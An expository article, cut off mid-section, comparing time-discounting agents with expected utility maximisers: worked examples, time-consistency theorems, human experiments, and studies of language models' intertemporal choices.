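# Time-discounting agents compared with expected utility maximisers

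## Expected utility and discounting: what each agent computes

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, between options with different consequences. An agent can be a person, firm, government or computer program. Consequences can be hard to compare because the agent may not know which will follow from an action, and some may come much later than others. Expected utility theory deals with the uncertainty by weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Discounting deals with the delay by giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use both, often in the same formula. Whether a discounting agent counts as an expected utility maximiser depends on how it sets its weights.

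### Weighing possibilities

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent prefers o. An expected utility maximiser works out this figure for every act open to it and takes the act with the highest one. (Its defenders derive the rule from axioms about preferences between lotteries.)

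The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60% and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Being dry but burdened has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Carrying the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order but leave the umbrella at home, because doing so would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for carrying it. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. It doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves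 every choice unchanged.

### Weighing dates

The walker's outcomes all fall on one afternoon. Suppose instead that rewards arrive one after another: r₀ now, r₁ after one step of time, r₂ after two. A discounting agent adds them up with a weight for each delay:

V = D(0)r₀ + D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …

D is the discount function. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares it to an exchange rate, with the future as the foreign country. Under exponential discounting, D(t) = γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Economists often use a discount rate ρ instead, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11% per step.

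With γ = 0.9, a stream that pays 5 now, 5 after one step and 5 after two is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55. A stream whose only payment is 16 after two steps is worth 0.81 × 16 = 12.96. The agent chooses the first stream, although its undiscounted total is 15 and the second's is 16.

Three agents will face the decision problems that follow. The undiscounted maximiser gives every date a weight of 1. The exponential discounter uses γ^t. The hyperbolic discounter uses 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weights fall. With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, chosen only for illustration, their weights look like this:

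| Delay in steps | Undiscounted | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.349 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0099 |

The undiscounted maximiser prefers the late payment of 16 to the steady stream, which totals 15. The hyperbolic discounter values the steady stream at 9.17 and the late payment at 5.33, so it prefers the stream, as the exponential discounter does, but by a wider margin. However, its weights fall steeply only at first, and it gives rewards delayed by 34 steps or more greater weight than the exponential discounter does.

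Neither of the people usually credited with the discounted sum recommended it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. His main answer gives equal weight to enjoyments at all dates, and he called discounting later ones "ethically indefensible". He still worked out the discounted case in the second part of the paper, illustrating it with a constant rate at which utility now counts twice as much as the same utility a century later, and four times as much as two centuries later.

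Ramsey kept the rate constant because generations using the same rule could otherwise disagree about the plan. If the rate were higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate they apply to distant dates, while people in 2000 would compare them at the high rate.

Paul Samuelson's version came nine years later, in a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". As Fievet (2021) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson wanted to measure utility, as his title says, and used choice over time to do it. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money at the start of a period, spends it gradually and earns interest on the rest. If the person maximises a discounted sum of utilities, the marginal utility of spending (the utility of one more unit of it) must change over time in proportion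 to e^((π − r)t), where π is the discount rate for utility and r the interest rate. An observer who knows both rates and sees how much the person spends at each date can work out the marginal utility of each level of spending. When the two rates are equal, spending stays constant, which suggested to Samuelson a way of finding π by experiment.

He assumed a constant π "for simplicity". At the end of the article he called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum, and he denied that it had any connection with welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no experiment had shown that people behave that way.

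The formula also doesn't specify why the later reward counts for less, so two agents with the same γ can discount for quite different reasons. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" for favouring immediate utility over delayed utility as such. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists three functions of γ: expressing a preference about time, representing uncertainty about when the task will end, and making learning more stable by damping errors from distant rewards.

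### Planning over several steps

An agent usually acts, sees what happens and acts again, rather than choosing between reward streams laid out in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) formalise this in *Time Consistent Discounting*. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward and an observation. The history is the record of these up to a given moment. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history, including those that never occur. The agent values a policy by multiplying the expected reward at each date under that policy by the weight for that date, then adding up the results.

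A small decision tree shows how an agent finds the best policy. A grower can sell a crop now for 6 or leave it to ripen. After one step, the grower learns whether the weather has been good or bad, each with probability one half. After good weather, the crop sells for 10 at once or 12 one step later. After bad weather, it sells for 4 at once or 3 one step later, because it has begun to rot. The grower has three decision points with two actions each, which gives eight policies.

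The grower need not value all eight. Backward induction starts from the last decisions and works towards the first. With γ = 0.9:

- After good weather, holding is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which beats 10, so the grower holds.
- After bad weather, holding is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is less than 4, so the grower sells.
- Letting the crop ripen therefore leads to 10.8 or 4 with equal chances, an average of 7.4. That average lies one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66 now. This beats 6, and the grower waits.

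A grower who doesn't discount makes the same choices, with a value of 8 for waiting. But at γ = 0.8, holding after good weather is worth 9.6, less than the 10 from selling, so the grower would sell in either weather. The average of 10 and 4 is 7, which is worth 5.6 at the start, so the grower sells for 6 then instead of waiting. The grower's policy still includes a choice for after good weather, and the comparison at the start depended on that choice, even though the grower will never get to make it.

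In the third step of the calculation, the grower worked out a value as seen from step one and carried it back to the start by multiplying by a single number. This is valid if the agent at step one weighs the remaining dates in the same proportions as the agent at the start. Exponential discounting meets this condition, and so do less regular weights, as long as each weight is attached to a fixed date. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses such general sequences of weights, with the corresponding step-by-step equations for the value of a history (Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman).

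### When the two rules are rivals

The grower averaged over the weather by probability and over time by discount factor, and expected utility theory allows an agent to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal one that sets aside which values are appropriate. An outcome can be an entire history, and its utility can be any number, including a weighted sum of the rewards in it. An agent that maximises the expected value of such a sum, with a weight for each date that does not change as time passes, is an expected utility maximiser whose utility function favours some dates over others. The undiscounted maximiser is another, which weights all dates equally. The two agents value histories differently but follow the same rule of choice.

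One can also build the discount weights into the rewards. With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 at a delay of two steps becomes 8.1, and an undiscounted agent with these new rewards faces the same problem as a discounting agent with the original ones. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because it allows far more complicated preferences about timing than any list of weights. They also note that it lacks an explicit parameter for how short-sighted the agent is.

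The identity requires the rewards to be in the right units. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) warned that the utility inferred from choices over time need not be the same quantity as the utility inferred from gambles. He sketched a formula that included risk, in which he took the expected utility at each date, applied a second function to it, and added the results over time. If that second function is curved, the agent is not maximising the expected value of any discounted sum. In the worked cases here, a reward of 10 is 10 units of utility both for choices over time and for gambles.

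Adding up rewards date by date also assumes that the value of one period does not depend on what happened in another, which expected utility theory does not require. Samuelson conceded in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could affect his choice between wine and milk today. Lattimore and Hutter relax this assumption by letting the reward for an action depend on the history. In one of their examples, a diner prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row, so the second pizza gives a smaller reward.

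A real conflict with expected utility appears when the weights change as time passes. In Strotz's example, he might give extra weight to a glass of champagne on 26 September because that day is his birthday. This is a fixed-date weight, which stays the same as the date approaches. The weight might instead depend on how far off the day is. This is a sliding weight, which the agent recalculates from each new present, and it will probably grow as the day gets closer.

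Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the weights of two dates stays the same as time passes. Seen from date 0, the weights of dates 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.81. Seen from date 1, they are 1 and 0.9. Date 2 still counts for nine tenths of date 1, and multiplying every weight by the same number changes no choice. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3 from date 0, and 1 and 1/2 from date 1, so date 2 drops from two thirds of date 1 to one half. If the grower discounted this way and could get 10 at date 1, then at date 0 they would prefer to wait for any date 2 price above 15. At date 1, they would wait only for a price above 20.

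At each moment the hyperbolic discounter has a utility function and may maximise its expected value. But that function changes from one moment to the next, and it may be that no single utility function over histories fits all of the agent's behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter prove that sliding weights avoid this inconsistency only if they are exponential. Fixed-date weights of any shape also avoid it.

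### How far ahead the agent looks

Weights that shrink quickly put a practical limit on an agent's view of the future. The effective horizon is the delay beyond which the remaining weights are too small to affect a choice. To make "too small" precise, one picks a fraction ε and asks how many steps it takes to cover all but ε of the total weight, which is the definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For exponential discounting the weights from delay h onwards add up to γ^h/(1 − γ), and all the weights together add up to 1/(1 − γ). The fraction left over is therefore γ^h, the same number as the weight at delay h itself. Setting it equal to ε gives

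h = log ε / log γ, rounded up.

With ε = 1%, the weight falls below the threshold after 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and after 459 for γ = 0.99. Ramsey's illustrative rate, which halves the weight every century, gives a horizon of 665 years. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead sets the horizon at the point where half the weight is left, which comes after 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

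An agent with a horizon of 44 steps still takes later rewards into account. If all rewards lie within a fixed range, those later rewards can change the total by at most 1% of the maximum the agent could have collected. But a large enough reward can still outweigh an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward 44 steps away outweighs a reward of 1 now if it is larger than about 103.

The other two agents have no effective horizon over an endless future. For the undiscounted maximiser, one unit per step and two units per step both add up to infinity, so it cannot rank them by total reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, uses average or discounted reward instead for this reason. Hyperbolic weights shrink over time, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, also grows without limit, so an infinite amount of weight lies beyond any finite number of steps. A common fix is to raise the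 hyperbolic weight to a power slightly above 1, which makes the total finite and changes the early weights very little.

An agent's horizon can also change length over time. Hutter considers an agent that gives each date n a fixed weight of 1/(n(n + 1)). From date 10, half of the remaining weight lies more than about 10 steps ahead, and from date 100, more than about 100. The agent grows more far-sighted as it ages, but its longer horizon never gives it a reason to revise a plan, because the weight of each date stays the same. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing as a model of people, who at age n perhaps seldom plan more than n years ahead.

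## A hundred dollars sooner or 110 dollars later

An agent can choose 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days. On day 30, it may choose again, now between 100 dollars immediately and 110 dollars the next day. The sums and dates are the same, and nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists use choices like this to show how an agent can change its plan when the weight it gives a reward depends on how far away the reward is. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, only these weights can make the two choices differ.

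A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 a day starts out planning to wait. It values the 100 dollars at 100/(1 + 0.25 × 30) = 11.8 and the 110 dollars at 110/(1 + 0.25 × 31) = 12.6. On day 30 it values them at 100 and 110/1.25 = 88, and takes the 100. Its preference flips six days before the first payment:

| Days until the first payment | Value of 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars a day later | Preference |
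|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.8 | 12.6 | Wait |
| 7 | 36.4 | 36.7 | Wait |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 44.4 | 44.0 | Take the 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 88 | Take the 100 |

The date of the flip follows from a little algebra. If a larger sum y comes d days after a sum x, the hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when the first payment is

s = xd/(y − x) − 1/k

days away. Here s = 10 − 4 = 6. A higher k moves the flip further from the payment, though never as far as ten days, and an agent with a k of 0.1 or less always waits for the 110 dollars. So hyperbolic weights don't produce a reversal for every pair of sums.

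An exponential discounter never reverses its preference between the two payments as they get closer, whatever the sums. The delay before the first payment reduces both values by the same factor, so the 110 dollars are always worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the 100 dollars. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the 100 dollars both at the start, by 4.24 to 4.20, and on the day they are due, by 100 to 99. With γ = 0.95, it chooses to wait both times, as does the undiscounted maximiser. Even an agent that halves a reward's value for each day of delay, which makes it much more impatient than the hyperbolic discounter, keeps to its first choice.

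### Why sliding weights must be exponential

The agent's preference reverses because the weight of one day relative to the next depends on how far away they are. For the hyperbolic discounter, tomorrow counts 0.8 times as much as today, while day 31 counts 0.97 times as much as day 30. The agent prefers to wait for the $110 only if the later day counts more than 100/110 = 0.91 times as much as the earlier one. It therefore waits when the payments are 30 and 31 days away, but takes the $100 when it is available today.

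One can do the same to any agent whose sliding weights have different day-to-day ratios at different delays, by picking two sums whose ratio falls between two of those ratios. This is impossible only when the day-to-day ratio is the same at every delay, which means the weights are exponential, γ^t.

Strotz reached this result in 1955 for a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period. The best plan gives every date the same discounted marginal utility, so if the weights fall by 5% a day, marginal utility must rise by about 5% a day. In a plan made at the start, the rise in marginal utility at date t depends on how fast the weights fall at delay t. In a plan made at a later date τ, it depends on how fast the weights fall at delay t − τ. The two plans agree for every t and τ only if the weights fall at a constant proportional rate.

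As Callender notes, people widely report the theorem as saying that an agent is time-consistent if and only if it discounts exponentially. That overlooks fixed-date weights, which are time-consistent whatever their shape. (Lattimore and Hutter's later generalisation covers agents with any set of weights at each moment.)

Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount weights that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their discount rate were constant.

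### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic weights are awkward in calculations because their ratio changes at every step. In 1997 the economist David Laibson used a simpler form, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. Its weights are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

where β and δ both lie between 0 and 1. The factor δ works like an ordinary discount factor. The factor β lowers the value of everything that is not immediate, by the same proportion whatever the delay.

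*Function-coherent gambles* (2025) illustrates the model with β = 0.7 and a monthly δ of 0.95. Suppose the 110 dollars come one month after the 100, and a dollar is still one unit of utility. When the 100 dollars are available at once, the 110 are worth only 0.7 × 0.95 × 110 = 73.2, so the agent takes the 100. When both payments lie in the future, β multiplies both values and doesn't affect the choice. Discounted to the date of the sooner payment, the 110 dollars are worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, so the agent plans to wait. It changes its mind only when the first payment becomes immediate, whereas the hyperbolic discounter did so several days ahead. The agent reverses its choice whenever 100/110 lies between βδ and δ.

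The same paper measures utility by the square root of the sum of money. On that scale, 110 dollars are worth only 4.9% more than 100. A month's delay lowers discounted utility by 5%, so the agent always prefers the 100 dollars, however far off the two payments are. To infer discount weights from choices about money, an experimenter therefore has to know, or assume, how utility depends on money.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the agent has a β below 1. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that the usual pattern can come from an agent whose discount factor is randomly either 0.4 or 0.9. Suppose the factor is 0.4 today, and the agent expects it to be 0.9 on four future dates out of five. It takes 100 dollars now over 150 one step later, because the 150 is worth only 60 to it today. For the same choice further off, it expects an average factor of 0.8, so the later sum is worth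 120 and waiting is the better plan. Whether it waits when the time comes depends on its factor that day.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Experimenters often ask people about the near pair of dates and the distant pair in the same sitting. If someone takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, it is tempting to conclude that the person will abandon the second choice when day 30 comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this conclusion runs together:

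- **Stationarity:** Adding the same delay to both payments does not change the agent's preference between them, as judged on a single day.
- **Time invariance:** The agent's preference depends only on how far away the payments are, so it gives the same answer on any day to a question about the same delays.
- **Time consistency:** The agent's preference between two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

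Three questions are enough to tell them apart. Four agents answer them below:

| Agent | Asked today: 100 today or 110 tomorrow? | Asked today: 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31? | Asked on day 30: 100 at once or 110 the next day? | Which properties hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Wait | Wait | Wait | All three |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | Take the 100 | Wait | Take the 100 | Time invariance only |
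| No discounting, except that money today counts 1.2 times as much because rent is due | Take the 100 | Wait | Wait | Time consistency only |
| Exponential, but γ drops from 0.95 to 0.85 by day 30 | Wait | Wait | Take the 100 | Stationarity only |

Stationarity requires the first and second answers to match, time invariance the first and third, and time consistency the second and third. If two of these pairs match, the remaining pair must too, so any two of the properties imply the third. Halevy proves this result for all sums and dates using the same steps.

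The hyperbolic discounter and the agent whose rent is due give the same answers today, but only the hyperbolic discounter will change its mind. Predicting this change from today's answers requires the extra assumption of time invariance.

A rational agent has no obvious reason to satisfy stationarity for its own sake. Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. In his example, a person's preferences about drinking wine violate stationarity, but they never disagree with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10. Callender makes a similar point about people who care about the pattern of their meals as well as what each meal contains. The case for exponential discounting therefore has to rest on the other two properties.

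### Can a trader exploit the reversal?

The usual argument for time consistency is that an agent without it can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it willingly accepts. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Here is one for the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25, which begins with a ticket for 100 dollars on day 30:

1. On day 0, a trader offers to replace the ticket with one for 110 dollars on day 31, for a fee of 50 cents. The agent values the new ticket at 12.57 and the old one at 11.76. The gain of 0.81 is larger than the fee, so it accepts.
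2. On day 30, the trader offers the old ticket back for a fee of 10 dollars. The agent values 110 dollars tomorrow at 88, and 100 dollars now minus the fee at 90. It accepts again.

The agent now has the ticket it began with and is 10.50 dollars poorer. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 might pay for the first swap, but the trader would have to pay it at least 4.50 dollars to make the second. (The hyperbolic discounter could also avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, which is what a sophisticated agent would do.)

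Callender builds this into what he considers the best available argument for exponential discounting. The threat of exploitation supports time consistency. Time invariance rests on a long-standing philosophical view, held by Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls among others, that a difference in date is no reason to care more or less about something. Together the two properties imply stationarity. With some standard axioms about preferences over dated rewards, stationarity yields exponential weights. Callender thinks that the argument is valid but that neither of its main premises holds up.

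He first asks what counts as a reversal. A person who gives different answers to two questions on one day has not changed their mind, although economists sometimes call this violation of stationarity a "static preference reversal". The distinction also matters to the trader, who might offer the first swap to the agent whose rent is due today because of its answers that day. The agent will take the swap if it can pay the fee later, but on day 30 it will refuse to swap back, and the trader will have to pay 110 dollars in return for 100.

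Even when an agent's preferences truly reverse, a trader can exploit the reversal only if they know when the agent will change its mind and at what prices. Callender points out that people seldom meet such traders and can reasonably expect not to. The reversal may also be too small for anyone to bother with. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 differ from the exponential weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 by only one hundredth, and perhaps nobody will ever offer a bet that exploits the difference. He adds that philosophers have disputed for decades whether exposure to a sure loss makes a person's probabilities irrational, and he finds the argument no stronger when applied to preferences.

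These replies are good answers to the claim that every non-exponential discounter is irrational. They are a weaker defence of the agent in the example. Even if no trader turns up, that agent gets a result it planned to avoid. From day 0 to day 23 it prefers to wait for the 110 dollars on day 30, but then it takes the 100. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the earlier preference or the later one should count.

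Callender doubts that the earlier preference has any special authority. Tastes, information and values all change, and someone who buys an orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems odder than someone who doesn't. But he accepts that it is fair to demand consistency when little changes in between, as when a person sets an alarm clock in the evening. Choosing about money a month ahead seems more like setting the alarm than buying the car, unless the person's finances change.

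He argues against time invariance on the grounds that other things almost always change as time passes. People age, and they know roughly how long they can expect to live, so a ten-year delay can reasonably matter more to someone of 80 than to someone of 30. Moving the whole world forward by a year with nothing else altered would amount to renaming the dates. For this reason, some economists defend "time consistent hyperbolic discounting", in which the weights depend on the calendar date.

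He also points out that exponential discounting doesn't make an agent prudent, because the discount rate can be arbitrarily high, and that it doesn't rule out regret. A person with a high constant rate may spend a fortune in one weekend and wish on Monday that they hadn't, because past pleasures now count for little. The guarantee that an exponential discounter will keep to its plan covers only choices about the future.

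### What people do

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to make them indifferent to receiving 15 dollars at once. The median answers were 20 dollars after a month, 50 after a year and 100 after ten years. Converted into continuously compounded annual rates, those are:

- 12 × ln(20/15) = 345% over a month
- ln(50/15) = 120% over a year
- ln(100/15)/10 = 19% over ten years

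An exponential discounter with linear utility would give the same rate each time. A simple hyperbola doesn't fit these answers either, because k would have to be 4 a year for the first, 2.3 for the second and less than 0.6 for the third. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports another set of Thaler's questions, for which the rates were 277%, 139% and 63%, again falling as the delay grew. All the payments were hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that twice the money brings twice the utility.

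Curves fitted to individuals' choices show the same pattern. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, analysed how young adults chose between an imaginary sum available at once and another available after a delay. "Hyperbola-like" functions described their choices better than exponential ones.

Other experimenters tested directly for the switch in preference. Leonard Green and colleagues (1994) offered people choices such as 20 dollars now or 50 in three months, then added the same delay to both payments. People who had chosen the smaller sum often switched to the larger one. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, shortened both delays instead, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one. They concluded that stationarity has no place in models of human choice.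 Their result is strong evidence against stationarity, but testing time consistency requires asking people about the same dates again once those dates are closer.

Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He recruited them through tutorials they had to attend anyway, so collecting a delayed payment took no extra effort. Each student chose between 100 dollars and sums from 99 to 110 dollars paid one week later. They answered once with the earlier payment due that day and once with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second set of choices again, with the earlier payment now due immediately. They also went through the same lists at a tenth of the stakes. Halevy paid most students for a choice at the lower stakes and a few, picked at random, for one at the higher stakes.

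A coin toss decided whether the original or the repeated choice about week four would count. That could have encouraged students to give matching answers as a hedge, so Halevy ran a second version in which only the repeated choice counted, and the students did not know in advance what they would face. These are the results for the 100-dollar lists:

| Properties satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
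|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

The hyperbolic discounter in the opening example satisfies only time invariance, and few students did the same. In the main experiment 12 did, but only 3 of them were more impatient about immediate money than about distant money, as hyperbolic weights would predict. The other 9 were less impatient about immediate money. In the second version, 5 of the 6 students who satisfied only time invariance fit the prediction, but that is still a small share of the 59 students.

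Of the 61 time-inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 had stationary preferences, so a test on a single day would have missed them. The opposite error is also possible, since 15 of the 51 students with non-stationary preferences were time-consistent. Callender describes such people as "many and perhaps most" of the non-stationary subjects in the studies that tested all three properties, but Halevy's numbers are lower, at 15 out of 51 and 3 out of 25.

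In the table, even a one-dollar difference between two answers counts as a violation, though some of these differences are probably due to carelessness. Allowing for them raises the share of time-consistent students in the main experiment from 48% to 60%.

Shortage of cash explains some of the rest. In the main experiment, 37 students became more impatient about the week-four choice when the day arrived. Eighteen of them were among the 25 who, in at least one list, chose the immediate 100 dollars over every larger sum offered, including 110 dollars a week later. Halevy thinks that many of them needed money quickly. Other students may not have trusted the experimenter to pay at first, and so allowed for the risk that a delayed reward would never arrive.

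Callender reports similar findings from a field experiment by Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) in rural Nigeria. Of the subjects, 43.4% violated time consistency, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. Violating time invariance was the most common of the three kinds of violation. People who had stationary preferences but were still inconsistent tended to be short of cash after unexpected losses of income. If time consistency only requires an agent to keep its plan when it has learned nothing unforeseen, these people may not have violated it.

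Estimates of how many people become less impatient as delays grow differ widely. Halevy cites figures from 17%, in an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger, to 54%, in one by Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin. Both are far below Kirby and Herrnstein's 34 out of 36. What people are choosing may also matter. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people were time-inconsistent about when to do work but not about when to receive money. Halevy suspects that the experiment's design caused this difference, because people made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online.

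### What language models do

*Utility Engineering* (2025) put much the same questions to language models, which chose between 1,000 dollars now and a sum from 500 to 30,000 dollars some months later. The sum at which a model switches to waiting gives the weight it puts on money after that delay. If it needs 2,000 dollars to wait a year, the weight is one half. A hyperbola fit the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, but an exponential curve did not. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit worsened. The analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

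The paper takes this to mean that larger models care considerably about future value, but the shape of the curve doesn't settle that, because a hyperbolic curve can discount the future arbitrarily steeply. Nor does it apply to models that don't produce a regular curve, and there may be many of these. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, most models did not show the expected steady relationship between these and the choice to wait.

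Some studies include checks for this problem. *EconEvals* (2025) offers a model 100 dollars now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asks each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and reports a reliability score and the annual interest rate that best fits the answers. In a separate test, it states an interest rate in the prompt and checks whether the model can apply it. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) multiplies both sums by eight different scale factors, keeping their ratio fixed, to separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the size of the sums.

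*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models would adjust their patience when told to. The models saw lists of choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and named the point at which they would switch to the later payment. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini were clearly more patient when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. Some models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction to the instructions. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied widely.

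The clearest comparison with people comes from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum some days later. Two small Qwen models, a Gemini model and a Claude model had fitted k values between 0.0016 and 0.0025 a day, and no value exceeded 0.005 even when the Qwen models role-played a heroin user. An earlier study found a k of about 0.013 for people. Someone with that k would wait up to about 8 days for an extra 10%, while a model with a k of 0.0016 would wait up to 62 days.

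The models look several times more patient than people on this evidence, but the result changed when the researchers varied the later sum in each question to find where the answer flipped. The smaller Qwen model's median k rose from 0.0025 on the questionnaire to 0.018, which is above the human figure. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the researchers found a flipping point for only 10 of the 27 questions, although they raised the later sum to up to 20 times the immediate one. It once turned down 620 dollars in a week for 31 dollars at once, citing immediate needs. In another case, while playing the heroin user, it wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today and then chose the later payment.

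Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave each of 30 models 960 prompts about an investment that would pay 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 in ten years. Most prompts set a deadline. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment can arrive in time, so the correct choice doesn't depend on how the model discounts. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year payment 47% to 53% of the time with these deadlines.

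The model almost always chose whichever option came first in the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order, it gave the same answer in no more than 6% of cases. Averaging over both orders made these nearly fixed responses look like near indifference.

The strongest models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did much better, choosing correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models were following a shortcut, taking the early payment for any deadline under ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years, because the larger payment then arrives in time. Deadlines of 20 and 50 years give better evidence of a shortcut, because the smaller Claude models then started to choose based on the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7 did not, so the evidence that it used a shortcut is weak.

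A fitted curve summarises a set of answers and can predict answers to similar questions, but it doesn't identify the procedure that produced them. Suppose a responder computes no discount weights and asks for 1% extra for each day between two payments. It accepts a later sum in place of 100 dollars now if the sum is at least 100 × (1 + 0.01 × days). Its answers fit a hyperbola with k = 0.01 perfectly.

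A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.01, choosing between 100 dollars on one date and 110 dollars eleven days later, takes the 100 if it is available now but plans to wait for the 110 if the first payment is more than ten days away. The responder that asks for 1% a day wants 111 dollars for an eleven-day gap, so it takes the 100 however far away the payments are and never reverses. No discount function matches all of its choices, because it asks for 110 dollars to wait ten days and then 121 to wait ten more, but only 120 to wait all 20 days at once. The two responders give the same answers to questions about money now or money later, like those in *Utility Engineering* and the 27-item questionnaire. Finding out which one will reverse would require asking about pairs of payments that are both in the future.

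## A reward that grows while the agent waits

The hyperbolic discounter in the last example gave up ten dollars by changing its mind once. Lattimore and Hutter use a simple environment to show that an agent that changes its mind at every step can end up with no reward at all. At each step the agent either stops or waits. If it stops at step t, it receives a reward of t/(t + 1) and nothing afterwards. If it waits, it receives nothing at that step and chooses again at the next. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. The agent knows these rewards and rules from the start.

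### When each agent stops

Suppose the agent counts rewards at the current step and the next one in full, and ignores all later ones. Lattimore and Hutter call this a constant horizon, here of two steps. The agent values its options like this:

| | Stop at step 1 | Stop at step 2 | Stop at step 3 | Stop at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued at step 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Valued at step 2 | – | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0 |
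| Valued at step 3 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.8 |

At step 1 the agent waits, because it means to stop at step 2. By step 2, the reward at step 3 has come within its horizon, so it waits again. It always intends to stop next time and never does, so it receives nothing. The hyperbolic discounter planned to wait for the 110 dollars and then took the 100, whereas this agent plans to stop and then waits. (It is a naive agent. One that foresaw its own later choices would act differently.)

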